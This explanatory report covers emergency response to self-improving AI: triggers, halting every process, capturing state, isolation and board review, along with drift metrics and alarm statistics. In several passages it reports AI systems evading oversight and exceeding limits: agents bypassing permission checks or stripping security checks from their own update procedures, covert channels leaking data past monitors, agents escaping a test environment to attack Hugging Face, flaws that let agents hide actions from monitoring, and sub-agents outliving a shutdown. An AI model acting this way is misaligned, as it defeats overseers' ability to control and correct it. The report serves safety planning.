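# Emergency response to self-improving AI: halting the system, preserving its state and deciding what happens next

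## Self-modifying AI and the four-step emergency response

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the means by which it or its successor improves, so that gains can compound. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky later narrowed the idea to self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance at some task.

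Recursive self-improvement in AI was long a theoretical matter. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks that today's systems have made it plausible, but that there are still no clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Developers may nonetheless need a plan for a system that starts improving itself in ways nobody authorised. One proposed response has four steps: halt the system, capture its state, isolate it and its copies, and let a review board decide its future. No developer is known to have faced exactly this kind of emergency. The closest real events are pauses in training, such as OpenAI's in autumn 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that pause ended after the company cut off the models' internet access.

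The proposal relies on the assumption that a stopped copy of a system fairly represents it. That assumption is natural in ordinary computing but much less safe for a system that keeps changing, and how unsafe it is depends on what the system can change.

### Three forms of self-improvement

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ over what the "self" is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a looser version, in which the loop runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, and no single program rewrites itself. If the loop runs through a whole laboratory, switching off one model may not stop it.

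*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful way to sort cases of self-improvement. It classifies them by how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the cycle of proposing, testing and adopting changes runs without outside help. These dimensions can vary separately, and none of them measures intelligence. Together they distinguish three forms of improvement.

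Local improvement lasts for one task. A model given more computing time may well answer a hard problem better. But the next call uses the same model as before, as Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, points out.

Persistent adaptation carries over into later work. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness, the program around a model that supplies its tools and runs its work. A fixed core keeps the grading code and credentials out of the agent's reach and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of the core's own files. Other systems change the model itself. In an experiment that Huxiu reports under the name Self-Rewriting, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, the learned numbers that largely determine how a model behaves. It gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen and kept improving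 for eight rounds. Small models either gained nothing from the method or were damaged by it.

Recursive development, the third form, changes the update procedure, which is the code, data, tests and approvals used to produce a system's next version and decide whether to accept it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of Recursive Reward Improvement, which uses feedback about exploits to revise the guidance for generating tasks and marking schemes. This changes the standard that later versions have to meet.

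An example from Gong and colleagues shows why the distinction matters for safety. A coding agent finds a repair that works by bypassing a permission check. If the agent keeps nothing when the task ends, the fault ends there too. If it saves the repair as a reusable skill and scores well with it, the fault carries over to later tasks and possibly to a model that learns from them. If the agent revises the procedure for admitting skills so that security checks no longer apply, many later skills may be admitted unchecked, and an inspector who looks only at the current skills could find nothing wrong with any of them.

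Gong and colleagues write the persistent system at round t as Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ), where B is the hardware and execution layer, A the stored artefacts such as memories, skills and tools, and θ the model's parameters. An updater Uₜ generates candidate changes from experience, an evaluator Jₜ guides the choice among them, and the chosen change turns Sₜ into Sₜ₊₁. In local improvement, S is the same after the task as before it. In persistent adaptation, S changes while U and J may stay fixed, and in recursive development, U or J changes as well. Even a perfect copy of S would therefore not capture how the system was going to change next. To study the effect of updating, they use Zₜ = (Sₜ, Eₜ, Jₜ, Uₜ), where E is the environment that supplies the system's experience.

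They also sort the places where a harmful change can lodge, or through which it can travel, into five domains:

- Persistent agent state: memories, skills, tools and workflows.
- Model state: the parameters, where the effects of a change may be spread too widely for anyone to pick them out.
- Evaluation and environmental feedback: the tests that favour some updates over others, and the tasks from which the system learns.
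- Computational substrate: the hardware and execution components that enforce isolation and access control.
- Meta-level updates and co-evolution: revisions to the updater, together with the effects that interacting systems have on one another's learning.

In one study cited for the last domain, agents' behaviour changed even though their parameters were fixed. The agents could develop covert channels through repeated feedback on their tasks, and they leaked confidential information despite monitoring of their messages.

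The paper describes six kinds of damage across these domains. A system's priorities may drift, errors may build on earlier errors, and false or hostile material may contaminate stored experience. Safeguards can erode while task scores rise, the evaluator can become distorted, and unsafe tendencies can pass to successors, meaning later versions or separate systems that inherit weights, code, data or memory. The evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from experiments on single failures, which the paper acknowledges do not necessarily show that risk accumulates over repeated rounds of self-improvement.

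### How far AI now contributes to AI research

The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked there for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), a figure that also appears in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

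METR's central estimate is less certain than it looks. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

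The laboratories' own statements support this. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, up from low single digits before early 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 17 November 2026, describes the model as the company's first external release to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

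Commentators disagree about how significant this is. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own line for dramatic acceleration, although the company had said only that it might do so imminently. Salvaggio is sceptical and points to the redactions and their timing, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer employed at OpenAI, distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to making more of itself, from AI that controls the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, and treats only the latter as alarming. It also reports other sceptics' objection that spending on computing power has been growing even faster. METR considered a similar explanation and was confident that faster growth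 in training compute had not caused the speed-up. This answers only part of the objection, because laboratories also use computing power for experiments and for running the AI assistants themselves.

No one has yet shown a self-sustaining loop. METR found that human researchers still control the process at Anthropic. It also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveyed the research and found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but nothing that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement. Huxiu's overview, which runs to 21 November 2026, also finds that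 the full loop is still open. It notes that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of the code submissions involve very little human interaction. Persistent adaptation is therefore common and recursive development exists in limited settings, and either can go wrong without an intelligence explosion.

### The four steps

The response begins with a trigger, a measurement or event chosen in advance to start it. There is no agreement on what the trigger should be, and developers set different thresholds. Each step then uses the result of the one before.

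| Step | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | The trigger, an order from someone with authority, and a list of everything the system is running | A system that has stopped computing and updating, with a record of what stopped and when |
| Capture | The stopped system and its update procedure | A snapshot: a copy of the whole system state for investigators, with a note of anything missing |
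| Isolate | The halted system, the snapshot, and any known copies and successors | The same items without access to networks, credentials, users or other machines |
| Review | Investigators' findings and the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use | A decision to resume the system, return it to an earlier version, keep it frozen or delete it |

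An error in one step affects the steps that follow. If the halt misses some processes, the system will still be changing when its state is captured. If the capture then records the weights at one moment and the memory at another, the board will deliberate about a combination of weights and memory that never existed in the running system.

Security teams already follow an emergency cycle set out by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its guide SP 800-61. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) lists the four phases in the guide's second revision as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST replaced that revision in April 2025 with a third, built around the functions of its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, but the older phases are easier to compare with the four-step response. The trigger belongs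 to detection, and halting and isolating are forms of containment. None of the four steps corresponds to preparation, but they depend on it, since nobody can draw up a list of running processes or appoint a board in the middle of an emergency. The larger difference is that a team following NIST's cycle restores service before reviewing the incident, while in the four-step response nothing restarts until the review has reached a decision.

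RockCyber observes that the NIST phases assume a human adversary, who steals a credential, moves through a network and leaves traces. With a self-modifying system, the intruder and the machine under repair may be the same thing. The running system may no longer match the version its developers approved; according to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, drift in a library of skills can change behaviour even when the underlying model stays fixed. Responders must also check that any processes the system delegated work to have stopped, and that no successor has inherited the affected state. If an update has altered who may approve changes or order a stop, the boundary between the system and its controls has changed too.

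Shutting down an AI may not stop the sub-agents it has built. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considered an agent with a safety interlock that shuts it down once the combined projected power of the agent and any sub-agents it builds passes a set limit. If the projection passes the limit early, the interlock acts before the first sub-agent is complete. If it passes the limit only after a sub-agent has started, the interlock stops the main agent but the sub-agent carries on, probably with no interlock of its own. The paper described the general problem of stopping such sub-agents as unsolved.

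### Where the steps come from

No published document appears to propose all four steps as one procedure for self-improving AI. The sequence combines steps from separate sources and is not an adopted standard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed a suitable emergency response plan among its open research questions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses a broader class of emergencies.

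The first and last steps both come from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which describes a hypothetical single project under the US government. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and a board of technical experts would have final authority over whether it resumed. The data centres would always be cut off from outside networks as a precaution, so staff would not need to isolate them in an emergency.

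For capture, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises responders to secure the logs, record model versions and restrict access before a favoured explanation becomes the official account. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for self-improving systems, recommends a checkpoint, or routine saved copy, at every improvement cycle and an external circuit breaker that lets humans stop the process. Gong and colleagues cover part of the third step by calling for selective quarantine of affected descendants. They also want changes to an update procedure to require approval from an authority that those changes cannot modify or replace, which is relevant to choosing the board's members. LUMINA-30's *Recursive AI Incident Review Framework* is a reference document for reviewing incidents with self-modifying AI, but it is non-binding and now directs readers to other documents for practical use.

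The closest match is an anonymous playbook from AI Investigations (version 0.1, June 2026). Responders following it cut the agent's network connection, suspend the process with its memory intact, take a snapshot, and kill the process only if they cannot otherwise stop ongoing harm. They then search for sub-agents, scheduled tasks and new accounts. Isolation comes first in the playbook but third in the four-step response. Isolating the agent first has the advantage of limiting the damage it can do while people decide what to do with it.

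### An example system

A hypothetical system illustrates the steps. It is built around a language model with one trillion parameters, and a training job keeps adjusting the model's weights while it is in use. The model reads files, runs experiments and starts other jobs through tool code, which it can edit. It also writes notes to a memory store and reads them in later tasks. Its work runs through 200 worker processes, each with its own context (the text the model has in view at that moment) and possibly an action in progress. An update procedure determines which new weights and tool edits come into use.

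In the notation above, the weights are part of θ, the tool code and memory store are part of A, and the machines are part of B. The notation has no letter for the 200 workers' contexts and unfinished actions, because S covers only what persists.

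## What should trigger the response

A developer could start the emergency response because a system has become too capable, because its behaviour or rate of improvement has changed, or because of a specific event, such as an unapproved edit to the update procedure. Published policies on self-improvement rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has promised to act. These thresholds are poorly suited to the emergency because the danger is an unauthorised change, which a fairly weak system can make and a very capable one may never make.

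### Thresholds and pause commitments

Anthropic (2026) says that it published the first such policy in September 2023 and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI may continue developing a High model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but must meet a higher standard of security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist or by a full generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical,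 OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

The speed-based trigger comes late. A laboratory that worked at five times its 2024 pace for three months would have made progress that used to take 15 months before the trigger applied. The superhuman agent might appear sooner, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such an agent from current models, which already show superhuman performance in narrow areas. It also points out that outside evaluators checked GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement, and that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would allow a halt to end.

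OpenAI has declared a model Critical in cybersecurity, where the same rule on halting applies. In July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commentators in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) disagreed about whether the incident met the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought OpenAI owed the public an explanation if it did not, while another thought Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The threshold thus served as a condition for going ahead,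 and OpenAI had weeks to gather evidence, whereas an emergency trigger may have to work in minutes. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* stated a core commitment not to train or deploy a model unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. An older edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied the same conditions to storing a model, which matters for a response that depends on keeping a frozen copy.

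In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional commitment. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The company explained that capability levels had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that the political climate was against regulation, and that one developer might be unable to meet the highest safeguards without collective action. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. That April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework already allowed it to consider releasing a critical-risk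 model if a rival had released a similar one.

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research (version 3.4, July 2026) is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. For dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate over at least three model generations in which AI contributed little to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, so that further acceleration looks likely. The rate of progress must double, not just researchers' productivity. For example, if computing power and better algorithms together multiply a model's effective scale by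 nine in a normal year, they must multiply it by about 9² = 81 in a year of doubled progress.

Crossing this line does not require Anthropic to halt. It plans ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger tests of its safeguards, and risk reports reviewed by an outside expert.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, with an uncertainty range that includes values on both sides of the threshold, although it uses a different baseline. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic told investors none of its current models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations promptly. The threshold is therefore a weak basis for an emergency halt, because the company may recognise only in hindsight that it has been crossed.

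### Measuring drift with SAHOO

*SAHOO* shows how a developer could use a measured change to trigger an automatic stop. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, answers a task. Software scores the answer for quality, checks it against explicit constraints and measures how far it has drifted from a baseline answer. The results go into a prompt that asks for a better answer, and the cycle repeats. Because the baseline always comes from the initial model, small changes that would go unnoticed from one cycle to the next can add up and trigger an alarm.

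The Goal Drift Index (GDI) is a weighted sum of four kinds of change:

GDI = 0.38 Δ(semantic) + 0.29 Δ(distributional) + 0.21 Δ(structural) + 0.12 Δ(lexical)

- Semantic drift is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings, or numerical representations, of the baseline and current answers.
- Distributional drift is the Wasserstein distance between baseline and recent embeddings, roughly the amount of movement needed to turn one collection into the other.
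- Structural drift is the average proportional change in features such as length and number of lines, with each feature capped at 1.
- Lexical drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of word frequencies.

The weights and the alarm threshold, 0.44, came from 54 observations that people had labelled for drift. For example, an answer that scores 0.2 for semantic drift, 0.4 for distributional, 0.6 for structural and 0.5 for lexical has a GDI of 0.378, so the process continues. If a change in layout then raises structural drift to 1, the GDI rises to 0.462 and the process stops, even though semantic drift is still 0.2.

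A second measure is the share of constraints that the answer satisfies. A third, regression risk, estimates the chance that quality will fall back:

R ≈ Φ((Q_max − δ − Q̂)/σ)

Here Q_max is the best quality so far, δ the smallest drop that counts, Q̂ the next score as forecast from the trend, σ the past variability and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If Q_max is 0.80, δ is 0.05, Q̂ is 0.78 and σ is 0.04, the risk of such a drop is about 23%. A further adjustment raises the estimate when quality is clearly trending downwards.

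Improvement stops as soon as any of five conditions is met: the GDI exceeds its threshold, regression risk exceeds its threshold, an answer satisfies none of the constraints, quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row, or the task reaches its maximum number of cycles, usually 15 to 20. The experiment covered 189 tasks, 63 of each type.

| Task type | Quality, start to end | Mean GDI | Constraint violations |
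|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Fabrication accounted for 91 of the 170 violations. Quality also relapsed 170 times, but 117 of those relapses came from a single task where performance swung between two levels. SAHOO flagged that task.

Some of the figures published in *SAHOO* conflict. It gives the share of tasks that converged within the cycle limit as both 27.5% and 91.5%, but its count of 173 out of 189 tasks matches only the higher figure. It also defines a ratio of quality gained to drift and reports 0.60 for truthfulness, but dividing the mean gain (0.026) by the mean drift (0.354) gives about 0.07.

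The experiment had no comparison group that improved without the safeguards, so it cannot show that they prevented anything. The rule on constraints is also lenient, since the cycles would continue even if an answer broke all but one constraint. A more serious problem for an emergency trigger is that the cycles worked through prompts, so they are closer to local improvement than to a lasting change in the system.

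Even for lasting changes, the GDI would measure only outputs. In Gong and colleagues' example, an agent drops security checks from its procedure for admitting skills. That agent could give the same answers for weeks while the GDI stayed near zero. *SAHOO* acknowledges two further gaps: the index cannot reveal a fault that the initial model already had, and a system designed to evade detection might succeed. A model with evaluation awareness, which recognises when someone is testing it, might be such a system.

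### Triggers based on events

An alarm on the update procedure would cover the case that the GDI misses. Software can compute a hash, a short string that changes when a file changes, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. In the example system with 200 workers, an edit to the code that accepts new weights would produce a mismatch at once, even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

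A fingerprint is less useful for changes made through approved channels. The example system's training data changes all the time, so a mismatch there wouldn't indicate a problem. If the system has distorted the tests that updates must pass, the record may show a valid approval for a harmful update. Anthropic's planned logs come closer to catching such changes, since the company intends to have AI search them for training processes or data that depart from its published principles for its models.

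OpenAI already treats incidents separately from capability levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists detection, triage, investigation and external reporting under their own heading, next to its risk tiers. OpenAI monitors its models in layers, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether a person should intervene. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

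OpenAI also ran the new monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face attack. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but a test on one known attack doesn't measure how often the monitoring would raise alerts in an ordinary week.

### How many alarms would be real

Suppose that an uncontrolled change occurs in 0.1% of weeks, and that the alarm catches 90% of these changes but also sounds in 1% of normal weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, the alarm would catch 90 of the 100 uncontrolled changes and sound in 999 of the 99,900 normal weeks. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

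The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how often uncontrolled changes occur. Suppose an alarm catches 90% of them and also sounds in 1% of normal weeks. If changes occurred in 1% of weeks, about 48% of alarms would be real, and at 0.01% fewer than 1% would be. Nobody knows the true rate, since there are no known cases to count. Fewer false alarms also raise the share. If changes occurred in 0.1% of weeks, a fingerprint check that caught 90% of them and sounded in only 0.01% of normal weeks would be right about 90% of the time it sounded. A developer therefore has good reason to treat a mismatch in the update code more seriously than a high drift score.

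If 8% of alarms are real, a halt that would completely prevent the harm is worthwhile on average only when that harm is at least 12 times as large as the loss from halting. A catastrophe would easily meet that condition. But staff who get eleven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them, or their managers may raise the threshold until the alarm rarely sounds.

Starting with a short halt can reduce the total time lost to alarms. Suppose every alarm stops the system for one hour while people check it, and only suspicious cases lead to a two-week halt. If the check confirms 95% of real alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones, the 1,089 alarms lead to about 135 long halts, of which 63% are justified. Total time lost falls from about 366,000 hours to about 47,000. However, the check wrongly dismisses four or five real emergencies, in addition to the ten that the alarm missed.

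This works only if the check uses different evidence from the alarm. A reviewer who looks at the same drift score will tend to repeat any error in it. The first hour must also cause little disruption, so staff need to be able to stop a run without senior approval and resume it without losing work. Under those conditions, a developer can use a more sensitive alarm.

### Restricting self-improvement before any alarm

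Some critics would rather not depend on an alarm. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, called for earlier action. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe, and credited the demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. A restriction works even if nobody notices the danger in time, and the danger may be hard to notice. The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to unfold through many compounding gains rather than a single breakthrough, so there may be no obvious point at which to sound an alarm.

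Opponents of a broad restriction reply that it would stop useful research on weak evidence, since the self-sustaining loop is still hypothetical. Research into making self-improvement safe may also need self-improving systems to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", citing its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion as Anthropic's chief executive, but he still wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

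Anthropic's first step is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Its CEO, Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's leaders have instead proposed capability limits and would require proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each one, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

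The waiting period is the more practical of the two, because the delay is known in advance and nobody has to judge whether an alarm is real. It suits a laboratory that finishes one model and then uses it to build the next. The example system adjusts its weights while it works, so there is no finished model from which to count the 14 days. Its developer would have to limit how often new weights come into use, or require human approval for each change to the update procedure.

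## Halting the system

A halt is complete only when the system's computation, its updates and every process it started have stopped. No single switch does all of this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many of them. The developer therefore has to know in advance what to stop and who may order the halt.

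### What has to stop

| Activity | In the example system | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The job that adjusts the weights | The system keeps changing while people try to examine it |
| Inference (running the model to produce outputs) | The 200 workers | Workers carry out actions they had already begun |
| Scheduled jobs | Tasks set to start later, such as a nightly experiment | The system becomes active again after staff believe it is off |
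| Delegated agents | Jobs that the workers started on other machines | Work goes on under credentials that the halt did not touch |
| Automatic promotion | The code that brings new weights and tool edits into use | A version finished before the halt goes live after it |

These activities usually run under separate controls, so stopping one may leave the others running. If staff end only the training job, the weights stop changing but the 200 workers keep using the latest version. A supervisor program, which many computing services use to recover from crashes, may restart any workers that staff end.

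An ordinary outage at OpenAI shows another danger of a partial stop. According to OpenAI, a protective mechanism had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, but other automated systems kept queueing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the changes all ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. In an emergency halt, the queue might contain new weights or tool edits, which would take effect as soon as the system restarted. Responders should therefore freeze the queue as well as the processes. They should also begin with the programs that start other programs, or new workers may appear as fast as staff can end the old ones.

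### Rehearsing a halt

A developer can check beforehand whether a halt stops everything by rehearsing it with harmless jobs. Staff have the system start these jobs by every route it can use: on the same machine, on another machine, on a timer, through an outside service, and through an agent that starts another agent. Each job sends a signal every few seconds to a separate recorder. Someone then orders the halt, and the recorder shows which signals stopped and when. Staff also put a dummy update in the queue and check that it does not go live during or after the halt. The system must have no access to the recorder, because a system that can edit its own tools might also alter the recordings.

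If every delegated job stops in a small rehearsal, that is only weak evidence that the halt works. If 1% of delegated jobs survived a halt, a rehearsal with 100 jobs would miss the problem about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and reducing that to below 5% would take about 300 jobs. These figures assume that jobs survive independently, but failures are more likely to share a cause. For example, every job sent to one outside service might survive. Covering all the routes therefore matters more than the number of jobs. The developer should also repeat the rehearsal whenever the system edits its tools, since the edit may have opened a new route. No rehearsal covers routes that the developer doesn't know about, but unexplained network traffic or power use after a halt may reveal them.

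### Who can order a halt

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed design for ordering a halt in a government-run project. A junior member of the technical staff might be the first to notice that a model is trying to break out of its training environment, or has become persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers. That person could halt the training run immediately by telling a designated contact, the only person who carries out the order. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, so that it could not talk them out of acting.

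Keeping the run halted would require increasingly senior approval. The person who ordered the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The US president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data centres would have no outside connection for receiving a remote command. Relying on one contact keeps the procedure simple, but the halt would fail if that person were unreachable, so a developer adopting the design would want a deputy on duty as well.

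Hastings-Woodhouse draws on precedents from other industries. Anyone on a Toyota production line who suspects a problem with safety or quality can pull a cord that stops the line. Construction and manufacturing firms often have stop-work programmes, which let employees refuse dangerous work without fear of retaliation. After several fatal accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to speak up. The legal precedent is narrower. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), a US court protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As she notes, an equivalent right in AI would let an individual stop working but not halt the whole project.

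Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the most cautious policy is to let all staff halt a run immediately, although an insider could sabotage the project by pretending to have safety concerns. She considers an alternative in which staff may only request a halt and the compliance or risk team must review the request quickly. Even a quick review could be too slow in a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes radically superhuman within hours or minutes. She describes this scenario as speculative but not ruled out. Requiring senior approval to continue a halt beyond the first hour limits the damage a saboteur could do. Her argument is persuasive for a single halt, but a saboteur could still order one short halt after another, so the project would also need to record who ordered each halt and investigate repeated ones.

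### How quickly a halt must work

The time available to halt a system depends on how often it updates itself. If detecting a problem, deciding to halt and carrying out the decision take 3.5 hours altogether, a system that updates every six hours will complete at most one more update in that time, while one that updates every five minutes will complete 42. If each update improves the system by 1%, those 42 updates compound to an improvement of about 52% (1.01⁴² ≈ 1.52).

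OpenAI's current targets would shorten the delay. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

| Time until the halt | Further updates, at one every five minutes | Total gain, at 1% per update |
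|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 42 | 52% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 13% |
| 10 seconds (automatic) | At most 1 | At most 1% |

The 1% figure is illustrative, but the number of updates matters even if the system never improves, because investigators will have to account for each one.

Much of the delay in halting a system may come from communication between people, which practice can speed up. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But people still cannot respond within seconds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

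An automatic halt depends on the monitoring that triggers it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. At OpenAI, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

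People also need to follow up after an automatic halt. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious, to detect models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, argues that the alert is essential because a classifier that only blocks attempts will eventually fail.

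It may be best to automate the least disruptive part of the halt and leave the rest to people. In the example system, an alarm could immediately freeze the promotion of new weights and tool edits while the workers continue with the current version. That would prevent the 42 updates and cause little disruption if the alarm were false. Anthropic did something similar on a slower timescale in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it overhauled them. If the current version were already attacking other computers, the workers would have to stop as well.

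### Stopping the hardware

If software controls fail, a developer can cut off the machines. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assess methods that governments could use to halt AI development, many of which would also work for a single company. They see no technical obstacle to data-centre controls, such as switches that disable chips or limits on the connections between them. They give their lowest readiness rating to controls built into the chips and to software that monitors or restricts what the chips run, and warn that software may be easier to subvert.

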